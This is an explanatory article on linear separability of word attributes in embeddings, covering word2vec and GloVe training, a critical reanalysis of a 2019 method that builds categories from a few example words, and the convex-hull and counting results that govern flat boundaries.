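# Linear separability of attributes in word embeddings, and irregular regions of embedding spaces

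## Word embeddings, attributes and flat boundaries

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. All the vectors have the same length, from 50 to several thousand entries, so each word is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A program can then work with distances and directions between words instead of their spelling. A training procedure finds the numbers from a large body of text, on the principle that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. *Doctor* and *nurse* both appear near *hospital* and *patient*, so their points end up close together. In a static embedding, each word has the same vector in every sentence, so *saw* (the tool) and *saw* (the past tense of *see*) share a point.

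Directions in these spaces also carry meaning. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov et al., 2013) describes the best-known example, in which subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a point whose nearest word is *queen*. The paper's test questions also covered grammar, with pairs such as *dollar* and *dollars* or *walking* and *walked*. If plural number has a direction, a flat boundary across that direction should separate plurals from singulars. In practice such boundaries come close, but they include some words that don't belong and exclude some that do. These errors could come from the boundary, the words or the space, and it is hard to discuss which without knowing how the vectors are produced and exactly what a flat boundary guarantees.

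### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

The best-known training procedure is skip-gram, one of two methods in Google's word2vec software. It runs through the text word by word and adjusts the vectors so that each word predicts its neighbours, typically those within five or ten places on either side. Every word has two vectors, v for its role as the centre word and u for its role as a neighbour. The model's probability of finding *barks* near *dog* is

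p(barks | dog) = exp(u(barks)·v(dog)) / Σ exp(u(x)·v(dog)).

The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. With hundreds of thousands of words that sum costs too much. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with negative sampling. For each real pair the program draws between 2 and 20 random words and tries to raise

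log σ(u(barks)·v(dog)) + Σ log σ(−u(x)·v(dog)),

where the sum now covers only the random words and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is logistic regression, a standard method for drawing a flat boundary between two classes. In effect each neighbour word cuts the space in two, with the words it tends to accompany on one side. That is one reason to expect flat boundaries for grammar: *these* and *many* keep company with plurals, so training pushes plurals towards the same side of their cuts. It is no reason to expect exact ones, since *these* also turns up within five words of plenty of singulars.

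A word's frequency affects how much training data it gets. The program skips most occurrences of very common words, each with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text loses 98.6% of its occurrences. Rare words have little data to begin with. Mikolov and colleagues kept every word that occurred at least five times in a billion words of news, which gave a vocabulary of 692,000. With five neighbours on each side, a word that occurs five times has at most fifty neighbours per pass from which to learn the 300 numbers in its vector.

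Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from counts. Let X(i,k) be the number of times word k occurs near word i, with closer neighbours weighing more. They observed that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities isolate a difference in meaning. *Solid* is 8.9 times as likely near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely, while for *water* and *fashion* the ratio is close to 1. They therefore wanted differences between word vectors to match the logarithms of such ratios, which leads to the target

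v(i)·u(k) + a(i) + c(k) ≈ log X(i,k),

with a and c as adjustable constants for each word. Training minimises the squared errors, each with a weight of (X/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 above. A pair that occurs once thus counts for about 3% as much as a pair that occurs a hundred times, and a pair that never occurs counts for nothing.

The two approaches produce similar results. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on the result that models of this kind learn the strongest patterns (the top eigenmodes) in a table that records, roughly, how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. A space of 300 dimensions has room for 300 such patterns, so it may not capture an attribute that only weakly affects which words appear nearby.

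Static vectors are still in use, partly because they take little compute and are comparatively easy to interpret. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe on about twice as much text as one 2014 version and kept all 1.29 million words that occurred at least 20 times. The new 300-dimensional vectors scored 71.8% on a standard analogy test, compared with 71.7% for the old ones.

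A large language model starts in a similar way. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table before processing any context. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) tracked these tables through the training of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. Both models have separate input and output tables and 50,688 tokens, of which 28,000 are whole words or beginnings of words and the rest are continuation fragments. Distances between token vectors agreed best with semantic and syntactic measures of the vocabulary about 15% of the way through training. The vectors of rare words kept traces of their random starting values, which is consistent with how the input table is trained, since a batch of text corrects a token's row only if the token occurs in that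 batch.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analysed an idealised model that predicts the next word and found that its output vectors, like those of word2vec, encode the main patterns of a co-occurrence table. In this table, however, the columns are whole preceding contexts instead of single neighbouring words, and it matters only whether a word ever follows a context, not how often. Static embeddings also differ from a language model's input vectors in how they are used. A static embedding is the final representation of a word, whereas a token's input vector passes through dozens of later layers, which can work out number or tense from the sentence. The input vectors themselves therefore need not hold these attributes in a tidy form.

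### A boundary in two dimensions

An attribute is a property that some words have and others lack, such as being plural, being in the past tense or naming a country. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding places six words as follows.

| Singular | Vector | Plural | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | dogs | (2, 4) |
| cat | (2, 0) | cats | (3, 3) |
| table | (4, 1) | tables | (5, 4) |

A hyperplane is the set of points v for which w·v = b, given a direction w and a threshold b. In two dimensions it is a straight line, in three a plane, and in 300 a flat surface of 299 dimensions. With w = (0, 1) and b = 2, the score w·v is the second coordinate. The plurals score 4, 3 and 4, and the singulars score 1, 0 and 1. The points with w·v ≥ b form a half-space, which here contains the plurals and no other words, so the two sets are linearly separable. The margin is the distance from the boundary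 to the nearest point. *Dog*, *table* and *cats* all lie one unit away, so the margin is 1.

If we add *mouse* at (6, 1) and *mice* at (6, 1.5), *mice* is a missed member under the old threshold, meaning a word that belongs to the category but falls outside the half-space. (A wrong member is a word that falls inside but does not belong.) Lowering the threshold to 1.25 classifies all eight words correctly again, but the margin shrinks to 0.25. Separability does not reflect this change because it is a yes-or-no property. The plurals are still separable, but a small change to one vector could now put that word on the wrong side of the boundary.

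Nobody can see where to draw the boundary in a real embedding, so researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the attribute from a word's vector. They give an algorithm words labeled with the attribute, it finds w and b, and they test the result on words they held back. Some algorithms, notably the support vector machine, find the boundary with the widest margin.

### Four claims about linearity

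When someone writes that an embedding encodes plural number linearly, the sentence can mean at least four things.

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Exact separation | Some w and b give w·v ≥ b for every member and w·v < b for every other known word |
| Near separation | Some w and b do this for all but a small share of the known words |
| Transfer | A boundary fitted to some words also sorts words that played no part in the fitting |
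| Constant offset | The difference between paired words, such as dogs − dog, is the same vector for every pair |

A single word can prevent exact separation. If *mice* were at (3, 0.8), it would lie inside the triangle formed by *dog*, *cat* and *table*. Any half-space that contains a triangle's three corners also contains its interior, so no line could separate the singulars from the plurals. The line at height 2 would still classify seven of the eight words correctly, but high accuracy can be misleading when a category is small. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, for example, twelve are names of months. A boundary that makes 50 mistakes is 99.9% accurate, but if every mistake is a word wrongly classified as a month, those words outnumber the real months by about four to one. A rule that classifies no words as months is even more accurate, at 99.976%.

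A probe trained on some words can fail on others even when a single flat boundary would sort them all correctly. Suppose *dog* is at (0, 0), *dogs* at (0, 2), *chair* at (4, 3) and *chairs* at (4, 5). The widest-margin line between the two animal words is horizontal, at height 1, so a probe trained only on those words classifies *chair* as a plural. A sloping line (second coordinate = 0.75 × first coordinate + 1) sorts all four words correctly, but nothing in the animal words alone would lead the probe to it.

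The same gap appears in brain recordings. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, recorded neurons while two monkeys followed a visual cue to repeat or change their last choice. In one monkey, a linear classifier could read the rule from the neurons while the cue was on the screen, but it did no better than chance when trained on some task conditions and tested on others.

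The dog and chair pairs also have a constant offset, (0, 2), but the probe still failed on them. If chair and chairs move to (0, 3) and (0, 5), the four words lie on a line in the order singular, plural, singular, plural. The offset is still (0, 2), but no flat boundary can separate the singulars from the plurals. In general, if every plural equals its singular plus a fixed vector δ, a direction w separates the two sets exactly when the range of the singulars' scores is less than w·δ. With w = (0, 1), the four words on the line fail this condition because the range is 3 and w·δ is 2.

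Separation also does not imply a constant offset. With *dog* at (0, 0), *cat* at (4, 0), *dogs* at (3, 2) and *cats* at (1, 2), a line at height 1 separates singular from plural perfectly, but the offsets (3, 2) and (−3, 2) point more than a right angle apart. The sum dogs − dog + cat lands at (7, 2), six units from *cats*. Guaranteeing a constant offset takes much stronger conditions. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied image embeddings with several two-valued attributes. They assumed that classifiers trained on any permitted sample of attribute combinations classify every combination correctly, and with the same probabilities whatever the sample. They proved that, under these assumptions and standard training, each attribute value must contribute its own fixed vector to the embedding.

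Two arguments suggest that offsets between word vectors should be roughly constant. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, gives the usual argument that, for most neighbouring words, the ratio of their probabilities near *man* and near *woman* is about the same as near *king* and near *queen*. GloVe ties vector differences to the logarithms of those ratios, so equal ratios should give equal differences. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the same pattern from a model in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes that govern which words occur together. The ratio argument depends heavily on how close the ratios are, and test results vary accordingly. GloVe scored 75% on one set of analogies but below 30% on a larger, more varied set. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and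 colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to show how much a finding of linearity depends on the test words.

### What rests on linear structure

The title of that survey refers to the claim, which has several versions, that neural networks represent features as directions in their vector spaces. The survey counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and many of them assume linearity to justify a method. A linear probe needs a flat boundary that nearly separates the classes and transfers to new data. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to change, for example, the sentiment of its output. It assumes that the same displacement works from every starting point, so it relies on something close to a constant offset. Sparse autoencoders build a large dictionary of directions and describe each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. In the simplest design,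 an entry activates when a dot product passes a threshold, so the vectors that activate it fill a half-space. If that half-space includes vectors without the feature or leaves out vectors with it, researchers who use the entry to interpret the model will see the feature where it is absent or miss it where it is present.

Lee and colleagues propose specifying the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data before calling anything linear, and then requiring a linear readout to keep its average error below a stated tolerance. This amounts to near separation with the conditions and allowed error made explicit. They also insist that a model does not necessarily use every feature that can be read from it, and a probe alone is no evidence that it does.

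Hanselowski and Gurevych (2019), in *Analyzing Structures in the Semantic Vector Space*, built categories from a few example words. The categories often included words that no human would assign to them, especially when the vocabulary exceeded 50,000 words, and almost always missed words that belonged. The researchers suspected that these errors arose because the space is irregular in some regions and encodes the attributes in a way that no flat boundary can separate.

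## Building categories from a few example words

In their 2019 study, Hanselowski and Gurevych treat a word's vector as a sum of smaller vectors, each of which carries part of the word's meaning. They base this on how skip-gram trains. Each context in which a word appears pushes its vector in some direction, and the finished vector is roughly the total of those pushes. Pushes in the same direction make the vector longer, and pushes in opposite directions partly cancel. If vectors do add up this way, one can find a component that *November* and *December* share, which Hanselowski and Gurevych call a sub-vector, and then search the vocabulary for other words whose vectors contain it.

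### Roots and branches

Whether a word contains a sub-vector δ depends on how far the word's vector v extends in the direction of δ. If it extends at least as far as δ does, v contains δ. The condition is

δ·v ≥ ‖δ‖²,

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The words that meet it are the "children" of δ, and Hanselowski and Gurevych infer the meaning of δ from what its children have in common. Shortening δ without turning it makes the condition easier to meet. With 60% of the vector for *relation* as δ, they found five children (*relation*, *relationship*, *relationships*, *friendship* and *ties*). With 40% they found 17, among them *romance*, *rivalry* and *engagement*.

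To build a category from a few example words, the program adds their vectors and scales the sum to length 1, which gives a vector û. It then measures how far each example extends along û and takes the smallest of these distances, m. The category's root is α = mû, the longest vector in that direction that all the examples contain. Subtracting the root from an example v leaves its branch, β = v − α, which should hold whatever is specific to that example.

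With *November*, *December*, *September* and *May* as examples, the root's children were exactly the twelve months. *Hand* and *foot* produced nine words for parts of an arm or a leg, but not *arm* or *leg* themselves. *Man* and *queen* produced *man*, *king*, *woman*, *lady*, *girl* and *queen*, a category that makes some sense but has no obvious name.

Grammatical categories come from the branches. *Dog* and *dogs* share a root, so number should end up in the branches, which are what is left over. The branch of *dogs* had children such as *animals*, *birds*, *guns*, *planes* and *prisoners*, which have little in common except that they are plural. The branch of *walked* likewise had the past-tense verbs *ran*, *struck*, *threw* and *sat*. The branches of *walk* and *dog* did much worse. The branch of *walk* had only *walk* as a child, and the branch of *dog* had only *dog* and *wallet*,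 so the pair *dog* and *dogs* gave a usable plural category but no usable singular one.

Hanselowski and Gurevych later single out errors from a larger example. They took the root of *father* and *mother*, the root of *brother* and *sister*, and then the root of those two roots, which should represent family relations in general. This general root had ten children, including *daughter*, *uncle* and *grandmother* but not *grandfather* or *nephew*. Both of those words were in the vocabulary, since they appear as children of other branches in the same example. The branch from the general root to the brother-sister root had eight children: *brother*, *sister*, *Photo*, *joins*, *Announces*, *trademarks*, *Editing* and *Join*.

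Hanselowski and Gurevych describe *Photo* and *joins* as wrong members of the brother-sister category. That is slightly misleading, because the brother-sister root had only two children, *brother* and *sister*. *Photo* and *joins* are in the branch, which represents the difference between siblings and family members in general. It would be hard to list the words that should have that attribute.

### The boundary behind the rule

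Substituting α = mû for δ in the membership condition gives mû·v ≥ m². As long as m is positive, dividing by it leaves

û·v ≥ m,

so each category is a half-space. Its direction is the mean of the examples (the mean and the sum point the same way), and its threshold is the score of the weakest example, the one that extends least far along that mean. All the examples fall inside by construction, and the weakest lies exactly on the boundary, so the margin is zero. A branch also defines a half-space, with β as its direction and a boundary at distance ‖β‖ from the origin.

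For the examples *well*, *better* and *best*, the paper lists only *strong* as a child of the branch of *well*. *Well* should also be listed, because an example always meets the condition for its own branch. The zero margin probably explains the omission. The weakest example meets the condition exactly, so if *well* was the weakest of the three, a rounding error in the last decimal place would be enough to exclude it from its own category.

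The calculation uses no information about non-members, so the direction and threshold for months would be the same even if the vector for *trademark* were right beside that of *June*. The threshold also depends on only one word, the weakest example, which may have helped with the months. *May* was one of the four examples, and it is the month name with the most other uses. If it was the weakest of the four, leaving it out would have raised the threshold, and *May* might then have been excluded.

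Ambiguous words are more likely to fail a threshold because they tend to have short vectors. In *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, Schakel and Wilson (2015) trained word2vec on the lowercased titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. The vector for *june*, which occurs 73 times, has length 5.95. The vector for *may* has length 2.23, although the word occurs 2,229 times, mostly as an auxiliary verb. The other ten months range from 3.83 to 5.54. A vector's projection onto any direction can't exceed the vector's length, so in that space *may* would fail every threshold above 2.23, however well its direction matched.

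In general, û·v = ‖v‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the word's vector and the examples' mean. A word qualifies if cos θ ≥ m/‖v‖, so a longer vector can point further away from the mean and still qualify. Hanselowski and Gurevych give the length of the root for all twelve months as 2.084. With m set to this length, a vector of length 2.4 has to lie within about 30 degrees of the mean direction, while one of length 4 can be 58 degrees away. A vector shorter than 2.084 cannot qualify.

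Invented two-dimensional vectors can show both kinds of error. The example words are *June*, at (3, 1), and *July*, at (3, −1). Their vectors sum to (6, 0), so û = (1, 0), a word's score is its first coordinate, and the threshold is 3.

| Word | Vector | Length | Score (needs 3) | Score at length 1 (needs 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3 | 0.95 |
| July | (3, −1) | 3.16 | 3 | 0.95 |
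| May | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| trademark | (4, 6) | 7.21 | 4 | 0.55 |

*May* points exactly in the mean direction but is too short to be included. *Trademark* points 56 degrees away from the mean but is long enough to be wrongly included. Normalising (scaling every vector to length 1) corrects both errors, as the last column shows. The errors come from the choice of boundary, since a horizontal line at height 3 in the original space also separates these words, with all three months below it and *trademark* above.

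This all follows from the definition, but we can't tell whether it happened to *Photo*, because Hanselowski and Gurevych do not report that vector's length. They used word2vec vectors at their original lengths, and one of their examples shows an effect of length. The vector for *woman* (2.656) is longer than the vector for *man* (2.311), which they attribute to *man* having more uses. The branch of *man* had four children and that of *woman* had 46, including *child* and *husband*. When two vectors differ in length, the branch of the longer one tilts towards the root they share, so words about people in general can enter it. Hanselowski and Gurevych removed the tilt by keeping only the part of the branch at right angles to the root. That left 17 children, and the ones they list, such as *actress*, *pregnancy* and *spokeswoman*, fit better.

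Another possible explanation for *Photo* is geometric and unrelated to length. When a root comes from only two vectors, the branches' components perpendicular to it are exact opposites. So, apart from any tilt, the brother-sister branch points directly away from the father-mother branch, whose children include *woman*, *child*, *teacher*, *baby* and *doctor*. A word can score well on the brother-sister branch by being unlike *teacher* and *baby*, even if it is nothing like *brother*. This seems to be the case for *Photo*, *trademarks* and *Editing*.

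Rebuilding the same categories from normalised vectors would help to tell these explanations apart. If *Photo* and *joins* disappeared, vector length would probably be the cause, and if they stayed, the cause would be the vectors' directions. There is some reason to expect only a modest change. In *Investigating Word-Class Distributions in Word Vector Spaces*, Sasano and Korhonen (2020) compared eight ways of ranking words by how well they fit a class, and got similar results in most cases with normalised and original vectors.

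Normalising also discards the information carried by a vector's length. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, replaced words in Wikipedia text with artificial variants that kept the same contexts but differed in frequency. The more frequent variants got longer vectors. When they instead held frequency fixed and scattered some of a word's occurrences at random through the text, its vector became shorter. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, found that the squared length of a skip-gram vector is nearly proportional to how much the word reveals about its neighbours, which is almost nothing for *the* and a great deal for a Latin species name. Normalising removes this difference in length, which could let in wrong members that the original lengths kept out.

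### The category completion test

The examples are hand-picked. For a systematic test, Hanselowski and Gurevych assembled 13 closed categories, including months, digits, planets, US states and modal verbs, with 374 words in total. The smallest category, rainbow colours, has 7 words, and the largest, countries, has 116. A second collection has 28 categories and 1,146 words from Google's analogy test. This time they used GloVe vectors and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. They gave the program 10 to 40% of the words in a category as examples, and it had to find the rest.

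They scored the examples and the added words together by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of the output that belongs to the category, and recall, R, is the share of the category that appears in the output. The baseline is a program that adds no words. Its precision is 1 and its recall is the share of the category it received as examples, so with 10% of the category its F1 is 2 × 0.1/1.1 = 0.182. They also compared their method with a support vector machine (SVM) trained on the same examples plus 100 or 500 negatives, which are words from outside the category. All results are means over five random choices of examples.

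| Share of category given | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (adds no words) | 0.182 | 0.333 | 0.461 | 0.571 |
| Closed categories: root method | 0.349 | 0.494 | 0.646 | 0.678 |
| Closed categories: SVM, 100 negatives | 0.443 | 0.435 | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| Closed categories: SVM, 500 negatives | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.585 | 0.566 |
| Google categories: root method | 0.282 | 0.406 | 0.329 | 0.305 |
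| Google categories: SVM, 100 negatives | 0.357 | 0.267 | 0.218 | 0.201 |
| Google categories: SVM, 500 negatives | 0.468 | 0.474 | 0.429 | 0.395 |

In Hanselowski and Gurevych's table, the SVM with 500 negatives has the best score in six of the eight comparisons, including all four on the Google categories. The root method has the best score in the other two, on the closed categories with 30 and 40% of the words given. These results do not support the abstract's claim that their approach is superior to supervised techniques (classifiers trained on labelled words).

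The body of the paper makes the narrower claim that the root method needs about a hundredth as many examples as the SVM. The count is fair, but nearly all of the SVM's extra examples are negatives, which take almost no effort to collect. If someone drew 500 words at random from the 50,000 and labelled them all "not a month", there would be only about a one in nine chance that any of the labels was wrong.

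Ten of the 24 scores are below the baseline, which means the program would have scored higher by adding no words. All three methods fall below the baseline on the Google categories when 30 or 40% of the words are given. This is partly because the answer key is incomplete. Some of these categories are open sets, such as adjectives, but the test includes only a few dozen words for them. A half-space that contained every adjective in the vocabulary and nothing else would separate adjectives perfectly but still get a very low score.

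The root method's score on the Google categories also falls, from 0.406 to 0.305, as the share of examples rises from 20% to 40%. The threshold rule may contribute, because a longer list of examples is more likely to include a weak one, and one weak example lowers the threshold for the whole vocabulary.

The closed categories are a better guide to the geometry, but F1 combines the two kinds of error into one score. A category with the root method's best score, 0.678, could contain 51% of the right words and no wrong ones, or all the right words and almost as many wrong ones. Hanselowski and Gurevych do not report precision and recall separately. They also do not name the SVM's kernel, which determines whether its boundary is flat or curved, so the SVM's wins do not prove that a better flat boundary was available.

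The method did better on analogies such as France is to Paris as Germany is to Berlin. Plain vector offsets solved 71.7% of Google's analogy questions with GloVe vectors, and offsets averaged over many pairs solved 75.4%. Adding the branch of *Germany* to the root of all the capitals solved only 62.0%. Hanselowski and Gurevych raised the score to 79.7% by pairing *Germany* with each other country in turn and using the root of the resulting branches. The order was the same with word2vec vectors. A single branch evidently contains much that is specific to the words used to build it, which may explain *Photo* and *joins*, both children of a single branch.

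### The two suspected causes

At the end of their error analysis, Hanselowski and Gurevych suspect that the spaces are "irregular in some regions of the space and are therefore deficient", and that the attributes are "represented in the semantic vector space but are not linearly separable". Because the method works for a large number of words, they still think it should be possible to construct a space "where all the attributes are linearly separable", but they leave this to future work. Whether such a space exists depends on how many dimensions it is allowed to have.

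Their experiments cannot establish the second suspicion. A category is separable if any half-space separates it from the non-members, but the root method tests only one half-space per category, chosen without using any non-members. If that one fails, another direction or threshold might still work, as the line at height 3 does for the invented months. Proving inseparability requires ruling out every flat boundary at once, for example by finding a plural inside a triangle of singulars.

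Other studies suggest that much of the error comes from the choice of method. Sasano and Korhonen tested categories of English nouns that can be the object of a given verb. Ranking words by their angle to the mean of 200 known members scored 0.18 on average, where 1 means the right word always comes first. An SVM with a flat boundary, trained on the same members and 2,000 non-members, scored 0.34 in the same spaces.

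The non-members seem to account for most of the difference. A one-class SVM, like the root method, learns from members alone. *One-Class Classification* (2021) describes a form that finds the flat boundary farthest from the origin that still has the examples on its far side. Sasano and Korhonen included the one-class SVM in their comparison, with the option of a curved boundary, and it reached only 0.21.

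Word vectors can contain information that one method misses. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) tested skip-gram vectors on word formation, with pairs such as *able* and *unable* or *bake* and *baker*. Plain offsets found 11.2% of the answers. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise the target class, for instance words in *-er*, and multiplied its output by each candidate's similarity to the starting word. This method found 45.6% with the same vectors.

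The first suspicion is harder to assess, because Hanselowski and Gurevych neither define an irregular region nor measure one. They come closest in the appendix, where they say the space is more regular for more frequent words and give this as their reason for building the examples from only the 11,000 highest-ranked words, without multiword phrases. Google's *word2vec* release, the source of these vectors, covers 3 million words and phrases, so the examples draw on less than 0.4% of it. *Photo* and *joins* are therefore not obscure words with badly trained vectors, and they appear in the examples despite a selection meant to keep noise out.

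The 50,000-word limit in the category test had the same purpose. Hanselowski and Gurevych give no figures for the extra wrong members that larger vocabularies bring in, or for their observation that rarer words are less likely to appear in the right category. The extra wrong members could appear even without any irregularity in the space. The half-space stays the same if the examples do, so extra words can add wrong members but never remove any. If one unrelated word in 10,000 happened to fall inside, there would be about one wrong member among 11,000 words, five among 50,000 and 300 among 3 million. If a larger share of rare words than of common words landed in the wrong categories, that would be evidence that the space itself gets worse.

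## What mathematics says about separating words

A 300-dimensional space has infinitely many directions, so nobody can prove that an attribute is inseparable by trying them all. A single geometric check can settle the question, and it also shows how meaningful a successful separation is.

### The exact criterion

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those corners, including its interior. Two finite sets of points are linearly separable if and only if their convex hulls have no points in common.

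The score w·v of a weighted average of vectors is the same weighted average of their scores. So if every word in a category scores at least b and every other word scores below b, the same is true of all points in their respective convex hulls, and the hulls can't meet. Conversely, if the hulls don't meet and p and q are their closest points, the hyperplane halfway between p and q, perpendicular to the line joining them, has one hull on each side. Its margin is half the distance between the hulls, which is the widest any flat boundary can have.

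In the earlier example where *mice* moved to (3, 0.8), among the singulars, its position equals 0.2 × dog + 0.2 × cat + 0.6 × table. Because these weights are positive and add up to 1, no line separates the singulars from the plurals. In a real embedding, a linear programme (a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities) finds either a separating direction or a set of weights like these. Anyone with the vectors and a list of labelled words can therefore test Hanselowski and Gurevych's second suspicion, one attribute at a time.

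Whether two sets are separable does not depend on the scale or angle of the axes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out which properties stay the same when every vector v becomes Av + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t a fixed shift. A linear readout with a threshold still works, because its direction and threshold can change to compensate. Lengths, angles and the margin can all change. Doubling the second coordinate of every word in the toy example with *mouse* and *mice* widens the margin from 0.25 to 0.5 without changing which words fall on which side.

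Scaling every vector to length 1 multiplies each vector by its own factor, which can make inseparable sets separable, or the reverse.

### Words that no direction can single out

The smallest category is a single word. If its vector lies inside the hull of the other words' vectors, no half-space contains that word alone. This matters for language models because the final layer in many of them multiplies the model's internal vector h by an output vector for each word in the vocabulary, and the word with the highest product gets the highest probability.

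Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, pointed out that an interior word's score is a weighted average of other words' scores, so at least one of those words always scores as high or higher. The model therefore cannot score the interior word above all others, even when the context clearly calls for it, as in their example of *America* after "the United States of". Rare words tend to have short vectors, which makes them more likely to end up inside the hull.

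Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in small models trained on Wikipedia text. In one type of model they counted 6,155 interior words at 50 dimensions, 5,205 at 100 and 2,064 at 200. These counts are rough because an exact calculation was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate test. For each model they chose the lowest setting that would classify at least 1,000 words as interior, so the test could never have returned zero. Still, it did find words that the models handled badly. Even in the 200-dimensional model, the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities averaged only 0.1%. A simple model based on three-word sequences averaged 12.5% for its own top 500 among the same interior words.

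An exact test gives much smaller numbers. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, first ran a quick search for an internal vector that gives a particular token the highest score. If the search failed, they used a linear programme to find such a vector or prove that none exists. They checked 150 public models with 256 or more dimensions. None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unreachable token, but 13 of the 143 translation models did. Nearly all the unreachable tokens were single characters or garbled fragments. Only two were word stems, one of them *erecti*, which the tokeniser produced mainly from misspellings and rare clinical terms. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) describes the same check on two more language models, neither of which had an unreachable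 word.

This count only approximates the number of interior words, because many models add a constant (a bias) to each word's score, and a large enough bias can give an interior word the highest score for some inputs. The cleanest evidence comes from four translation models with 1,024 dimensions and no biases. Every token in them was reachable, so every output vector is a corner of the hull.

Normalising static embeddings to length 1 makes each word linearly separable from all words whose vectors point in other directions. The normalised vectors lie on a sphere, and no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it. A word's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with any vector that points elsewhere. This works even in two dimensions, where the points lie on a circle, so being able to single out a word is not evidence of what its vector means.

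### Counting the labellings

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of dividing n points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, state the formula for boundaries through the origin. A free threshold is worth one extra dimension, so for n points in d dimensions the number of separable labellings is

2 × Σ C(n − 1, i), with i running from 0 to d,

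where C(a, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from a. The formula requires points in general position, which here means that no hyperplane passes through more than d of them. Points in special positions allow fewer labellings. There are 2^n labellings in total, so the separable share equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

| Words in 300 dimensions | Share of labellings that are separable |
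|---|---|
| 301 | all |
| 500 | all but about 2 in a million |
| 602 | exactly half |
| 700 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | about 1 in 10^14,256 |

A probe trained on 301 words in general position will therefore find a perfect boundary for any labels, even ones assigned by tossing a coin. Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training words is thus not, by itself, evidence that the space encodes the attribute. But with 50,000 words, a flat boundary has essentially no chance of reproducing a random split, so one that separated all the plurals from all the singulars would be very strong evidence that the space encodes number.

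Similar results exist for predictors closer to language models. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear predictor that multiplies each token vector in a sequence by its own d × d matrix. For margins of order 1/√d, the number of random associations this predictor can store grows in proportion to d², the number of entries in each matrix.

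Cover's formula gives every labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings of 50,000 words put about half the words in each class. Most word categories split the words far less evenly. For example, there are only about 2.6 × 10^21 ways to choose five words from 50,000, while the formula gives about 10^795 separable labellings. Every five-word category could therefore be separable without changing the last row of the table.

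### Five random points

A calculation with random numbers shows how easy small categories are to separate. Each of 50,000 "words" gets a vector of 300 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the vectors contain no meaning. Any five of these words are then treated as a category, with the sum of their vectors, s, as the direction.

A member's score, s·v, is its dot product with itself plus its dot products with the other four members. The first is its squared length, about 300, and the other four average zero. Members' scores therefore average about 300, with a standard deviation of √(600 + 1,200) ≈ 42, and the weakest of the five typically scores about 255.

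For an outsider, the five products each average zero, so the score also averages zero. Its standard deviation is the length of s, about √1,500 ≈ 39. The largest of 50,000 draws from a normal distribution is usually about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best outsider scores about 165. Any threshold between 165 and 255 separates the five words from the other 49,995, and this fails for fewer than 1% of random choices of five words. The margin is about 1.2, which is respectable for vectors of length 17.

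Hanselowski and Gurevych's root method from 2019 uses almost exactly this boundary, with the weakest example's score as the threshold. For five of these random vectors, the root's only children would nearly always have been the five examples. The root of *brother* and *sister* had only those two words as children, the same result that two random points would have given.

The months are different, because a boundary built from four of them also included the other eight and no other words. With four random examples, any other word would need a score more than seven standard deviations above the mean to pass the threshold, and finding even one such word among 50,000 would be extremely unlikely. The only evidence that a boundary reflects meaning is therefore the words it includes that were not used to build it.

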